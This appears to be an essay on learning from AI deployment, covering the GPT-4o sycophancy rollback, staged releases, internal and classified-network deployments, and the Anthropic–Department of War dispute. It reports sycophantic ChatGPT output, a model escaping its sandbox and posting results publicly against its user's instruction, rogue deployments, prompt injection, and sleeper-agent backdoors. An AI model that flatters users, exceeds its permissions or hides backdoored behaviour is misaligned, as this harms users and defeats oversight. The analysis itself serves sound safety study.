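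The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Willison (2025) called the fault a big story and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

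Real users had already tried the update in the trial and liked it, so contact with users was not enough to expose the fault. The trial recorded ratings and patterns of use, and someone who enjoys a compliment may give it a thumbs-up. After the launch, people could also complain in words and show their conversations to others, and a stranger can often see flattery that the flattered person misses. Some of OpenAI's own testers had already sensed the problem, so public use confirmed a fault that a more cautious company might have investigated before the launch.

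OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let faults such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, and to sometimes offer a new version to volunteers first. It also committed to blocking a launch on testers' judgement even when the numbers look good. That commitment may be hard to keep, because a good score is much easier to defend than a tester's impression. OpenAI has at least shown since then that it will hold a model back, by halting the rollout of a more advanced model over safety concerns in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

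### Releasing a little at a time

OpenAI calls learning from use "iterative deployment". A company releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from each one to make the next safer. The company can then find faults while the models are still too weak to do great damage, and society has time to adjust.

The practice goes back at least to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published the smallest of four versions that month and held back the larger ones, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It published two larger versions in May and August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, it watched online forums for signs of misuse, and research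 groups at four institutions studied, among other things, how well people could detect the model's writing.

Solaiman and colleagues found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no evidence on public forums that anyone had done so. They warned that governments and other skilled groups would be much harder to observe. The nine months without observed misuse are also weak evidence about later models, since GPT-2's text may have been too poor to be worth misusing. OpenAI could not have held the largest version back for long anyway, because students at two universities had already built their own copies of GPT-2, and one group published a similar model.

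OpenAI now states the principle more strongly. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two ways AI might progress. If AI leapt suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, developers could only practise for that moment and treat current models with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI now says it did with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

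Miles Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 report and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that its new statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The 2019 report partly supports his account of the history, because it justified the delay as time to study the risks and for society to adapt, much the same grounds that OpenAI now gives for iterative deployment. The practical dispute is over the burden of proof. In April 2025, OpenAI released the update when its testers had doubts but no proof.

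The strongest reason for learning from public use is that small trials can miss rare faults. Suppose a fault seriously affects one user in 100,000 each week. A week-long trial with 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including an affected user, while 500 million users would include about 5,000. But a trial with a million people would almost certainly reveal the fault too, and only about ten people would be affected. The rarity of some faults is therefore a reason to release in stages rather than to everyone at once. It also does little to explain the GPT-4o case, because the flattery was common enough that even a small trial would have contained plenty of it, had anyone measured it.

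Learning from release also requires a way to withdraw the model. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because it ran the model on its own servers. But it published the weights of GPT-2, and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. A company can also lose control of a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

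Developers still use staged release. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that, because of security concerns, the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research in a sandbox, closely monitored use by staff, and release to outsiders.

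### Public access without internet access

The GPT-4o case is evidence about letting the public use a model, which is separate from letting the model use the internet. Users reach a chatbot over the internet, but the company can limit the model to receiving their messages and writing replies, so that it can't open web pages or contact other computers.

| | The model cannot reach the internet | The model can reach the internet |
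|---|---|---|
| Open to the public | A chatbot without web search, or a downloaded model on an air-gapped laptop | A chatbot that searches the web |
| Closed to the public | A model in a sealed laboratory | An unreleased agent that a company's staff use for online work |

A chatbot can flatter people without searching the web, so the same number of users could have revealed the April fault in an offline chatbot. If a model is kept secret, the public learns nothing about it even when it has internet access. Premise 10 is therefore mostly an objection to secrecy, and it counts against isolation only where isolating a model also means hiding it.

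An offline model with many users can still do harm through them, like the AI in the example of Alice. After the update that made it flatter users, for instance, ChatGPT sometimes urged people to act on impulse.

### Who bears the harm

When a company learns from public use, the public bears the harm of its mistakes. ChatGPT's users had not agreed to test a new personality, and most could not have known about it, since OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company says such behaviour in a chatbot raises concerns about mental health and risk-taking, but does not estimate how many people the update harmed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode was prompted by a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". A trial with volunteers partly addresses the lack of consent, because they know what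 they are testing and can stop, but bad advice given to them could still harm the people around them.

If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the company may learn a great deal, but restoring last week's version will not end the epidemic. OpenAI accepts this for the gravest dangers. Its *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Iterative deployment therefore suits only recoverable faults, and it helps only if a company can tell beforehand whether a fault would be recoverable.

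The argument from continuous progress also assumes that a stronger model will resemble the weaker ones people have already used. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of those lessons falling short. When a sandbox blocked the company's earlier models, they stopped and returned to the user. A new model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying, though years of experience with the earlier models would have led people to expect it to give up. In one case it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted its results on a public website, although its user had asked it to post them only in an internal chat.

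A misaligned model might also behave well on purpose until it was strong enough to succeed. Longer public use would only increase people's confidence in such a model.

OpenAI draws a more favourable lesson from the persistent model, because it found these faults during limited use by its own staff. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. This is iterative deployment without a public release, and it exposed far fewer people to the model. But the model's effects still spread outside the company. OpenAI soon closed the public post, but other researchers had already seen the method in it and used it in their own work. The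 method was a harmless way to train small models faster, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to take back.

### Models that the public never meets

A company that learns mainly from its own staff may have little reason to share what it learns. Apollo Research argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will first, and perhaps only, exist inside the companies that build them. A company can use such a system to automate its own research, which gives it a lead over competitors and hides the work from them, regulators and the public. Apollo Research worries that a misaligned AI could help build its successors, and that a few people could gain great power without outsiders noticing.

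An unreleased model can harm people who have never used it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists three ways this can happen: outsiders can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, or the model can pursue aims nobody intended. Tests before a public launch may come too late to prevent any of these. The Hugging Face break-in, carried out mostly by a model that OpenAI never meant to release, confirmed the third danger.

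Secrecy also takes away society's chance to adapt. METR gives the example of an AI that can make extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People who know that it exists can be suspicious of surprising pictures they might otherwise believe. A company can warn them by announcing the capability, without giving anyone access to the model. METR therefore asks companies to test models before staff use them widely, disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. It acknowledges that disclosure can raise the risk of theft, because thieves are less likely to look for a model they have not heard of.

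### Could outside testers learn enough?

Outside testers can study a model in secure conditions and report on it, so the public could learn something about the model without using it. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2019, when it gave some research partners secure access to versions of GPT-2 it had not yet published.

Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR carried out a more ambitious assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to the models, including their raw chains of thought, and to private information about how each company used and monitored its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them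 hard to shut down. METR expected that to change within months. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic as part of this work, imagining ways an evil Claude might launch such a deployment.

Public chatting could not have produced that finding, because it depended on knowing how each company supervises its agents. The finding's weakness is that METR worked with the companies' permission. Any of the four could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove private information about itself. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies affected its choices.

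*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, anticipated the problem. It proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors would not fear losing their access if they published something unwelcome. OpenAI has partly addressed the problem, though it still chooses whom to admit. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce will examine its models in a secure environment at its offices, under rules on publication, disputes and conflicts of interest.

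Outside testers probably would not have prevented the April 2025 launch. OpenAI's own testers had used the model and sensed something wrong, so lack of access was a smaller problem than the company's lack of a reason to heed them. An outsider with the right to publish might have given it that reason, but would have had to think of looking for flattery and know how much it mattered. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Examining the model would not have revealed this change in how people used it.

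Testers can therefore replace public release better when they check what a model can do or whether it evades control, which is also where faults could be catastrophic. They are less useful for finding faults that depend on what people want from a model and how those people change as they use it. To look for those faults, a company could first give the model to a large group of volunteers for several weeks, with its web access switched off, and have someone read the conversations of those who agree to it.

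## AI on classified government networks

Governments run commercial AI models on classified networks, where staff use them for everyday work. They keep these networks off the internet mainly to protect secrets, but doing so also shuts out the company that built the model. In 2026 the developer's lack of access became part of a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The court papers describe in unusual detail what a developer can no longer see or do once its model is running on such a network.

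### How the models got there

In May 2024, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had spent 18 months putting OpenAI's GPT-4 model on a cloud service that had no internet connection, for use by American intelligence agencies. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, so it could not reveal one analyst's secrets in an answer to another. Google sells a version of its cloud that customers can run on their own premises with no connection to Google or the internet, and in August 2025 it made its Gemini models generally available on it.

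American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the uses. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also describes the company as the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. Microsoft's service also dates from 2024, so the claim may count only companies that deploy their own models. There is little public information about what any of these models do from day to day.

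A classified network can connect thousands of computers. Some of these networks also have permitted links, such as data diodes, for bringing in files. A model on such a network cannot browse the internet, but an agent with broad permissions could reach secrets and systems far more sensitive than most of what it would find online.

### Secrets, attackers and weights

A question to an AI can itself be secret. An analyst who asks how much explosive would bring down a particular bridge reveals an interest in that bridge. If the AI runs on a classified network, the question stays on that network instead of going to the AI company's servers, as it would with an ordinary commercial service.

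Outsiders also cannot log in to the model or send it messages over the internet. They could still try to hijack it with an instruction hidden in a document, because intelligence analysts read what their opponents write. Without an internet connection, the model could not easily send secrets to outsiders, but the instruction might still distort the analysis.

The barrier also makes the weights harder to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, made the fullest early case for this kind of protection. (Lahav also runs Irregular, whose test environments were later found to be connected to the internet by mistake.) The report describes 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold a model's weights and five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

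| Level | Attackers | Budget for one operation, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang, or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

For Level 5, Nevo and colleagues recommend completely isolated networks for training and research, hardware that lets people use a model but not copy it, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Such limits work because weights are so large. Five hundred gigabytes would take a little over an hour to leave over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At one megabit per second, the transfer would take 46 days, which gives somebody time to notice, and the connection could still carry the model's written answers.

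In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reach Level 5, and that some of the work would take about five years and need help from national security agencies. The isolation slows research because researchers have to bring in all outside software and can work only at approved sites. A company that accepts these delays when its competitors don't may fall behind. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has since worked on detailed requirements for the level, but there is little public evidence of how close any developer has come. OpenAI's offline training environments are a step toward Level 5, although OpenAI built them mainly to contain its own models.

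An isolated government network protects only the copy of the weights stored on it. The developer keeps other copies, and a thief can target whichever is easiest to reach. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to store weights in as few places as possible, and every government installation adds another. Isolation keeps the risk from that extra copy small, but the model can still be stolen if the same weights are also on a connected server.

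Keeping a network off the internet does not stop insiders from taking data out of it. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. An insider could copy an AI model's weights in a similar way, since hundreds of gigabytes now fit on a thumb-sized drive.

### What the developer can no longer see or change

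Anthropic protects its commercial models in three ways, and only one of them works in much the same way on the department's systems.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes how the model behaves | Also shapes how the model behaves, with some different limits |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
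| Usage policy | Customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | Customers agree to different terms, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |

Anthropic also cannot read the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. The model's weights stay the same until somebody replaces it with a new one. The department and outside cloud companies first test the new model with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and can only respond to the department's feedback and requests. Much of this account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, but the California court noted that the government had offered no evidence against it.

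These limits make faults harder to find and slower to fix. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the public complained and the company ran the model itself. On a classified network, a user has to notice the fault, recognise that the model caused it, and have permission to describe it to somebody outside.

In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. When Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Refusals are the easiest kind of fault to report because users see them at once. But an analyst may never learn that a fluent summary left out the one document that mattered.

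Anthropic can still learn about problems from its commercial customers, since a fault in one version of Claude may well appear in another. But commercial use won't reveal faults that arise only when a model handles secret files or military tasks. The department could find those itself, but it did not train the model and may not know which odd answers point to a deeper problem.

### The fear of an off switch

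The department had been using Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It believed Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

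On 27 February 2026, the day after Amodei publicly refused to give way, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label lets the department exclude a supplier that might sabotage or interfere with its systems. Hegseth still told Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months while the department found a replacement.

Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the department, also wrote the department's risk assessment. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no such power. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company can influence a model only before deployment.

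The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael had called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or even shut off the department's use of Claude. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually told the California court that the department was worried Anthropic might deliver an updated model it had secretly trained to misbehave, and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

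This narrower fear is technically serious because isolation doesn't prevent it. The department would install the harmful model itself, much as contractors probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz. Testing might not catch it either. Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024 (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). Later safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong.

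But the same fear applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court added that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip something harmful into an update. Anthropic also argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms instead of disputing them in public. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic planned sabotage, but it doesn't protect against unintended faults, such as the recklessness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5 only after its hacking tests had gone wrong. A model with such a fault would get onto a classified network in the same way as a sabotaged one.

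### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. It also noted that while the department was calling the company a threat, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

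On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority left the president and the secretary to balance the risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

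The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the department used two different laws. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) covers the government's argument that the California decision therefore did not settle the appeal. The law in the California case is about an adversary who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The law in the appeal also covers one who may "otherwise manipulate" it, and training a model to refuse a task is arguably closer to manipulation than to sabotage. Katsas's concern about how Anthropic designs Claude is also compatible with the California finding that the company cannot touch a model already in use.

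The two courts described one episode differently. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. According to the California court, it was undisputed that Amodei had told the department Anthropic did not object to that use. The appeals judges, according to Stanciuc, described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation, apparently the same one. Anthropic had to ask somebody because it could not have learned from the model itself what Claude was doing.

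On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. A few days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. Meanwhile, the department may continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

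The majority's reasoning matters for AI safety whatever the full court decides. On a classified network, the restraint trained into a model is the only one of Anthropic's protections that still acts directly on its behaviour. The majority accepted that a supplier's power to build in this restraint can be a security risk. A refusal might block an unlawful order or a legitimate mission, and a developer cannot tell in advance which. But if governments come to prefer models that never refuse, the models on their most sensitive networks will have the least built-in restraint.

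### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department around the time the department broke with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it will provide the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It also says it will keep control of its safety systems, including classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses), and keep employees with security clearances involved.

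On paper, this gives OpenAI a better view of its models than Anthropic had of Claude. A developer is not entirely shut out of an isolated network if some of its staff are allowed to work inside it. But those staff could not freely discuss what they saw with colleagues outside, so they would still be unable to draw on most of the company's expertise.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the department also gave OpenAI technical access close to what it had first said it feared from Anthropic. A company that can update the classifiers on a running system has some power to interfere with it. This fits the California court's conclusion that the department's objection to Anthropic was about trust and had little to do with technology.

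In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was not neutral, since his company had just lost the department's business, but too little is public to prove him wrong. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the model's work OpenAI's cleared staff see, or whether OpenAI could stop a use that it considers forbidden but the department considers lawful.

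### The people inside the barrier

If an official asked an isolated model to compile files on the government's political opponents, the isolation would not prevent the request, because the official already has access to the network. Anthropic's usage policy would prohibit the request if it amounted to mass surveillance, but the company would not see it. Claude Gov might give the prompt a high risk score. Only people on the government's side could read that score, and the public record does not show who reads the scores or how they respond to high ones. Judges and legislators can investigate misuse, but secrecy limits how many people could report it to them.

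Military officials reasonably respond that a private company able to switch off a model during a battle would be a danger too, and that nobody elected its executives. The department can still turn off a model that misbehaves, so the developer's off switch adds safety only when the people in charge don't notice a problem or are causing it. Isolation makes both cases harder for anyone else to detect. It therefore protects against theft much better than against misuse or unnoticed faults, because a thief usually has to get past the barrier, while the users and the model are already behind it.

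A government could recover some of the lost oversight by giving security clearances to more of the developer's engineers, or to independent testers, and letting them read samples of the model's work. Each person cleared would also be another insider who might leak secrets or steal the weights.
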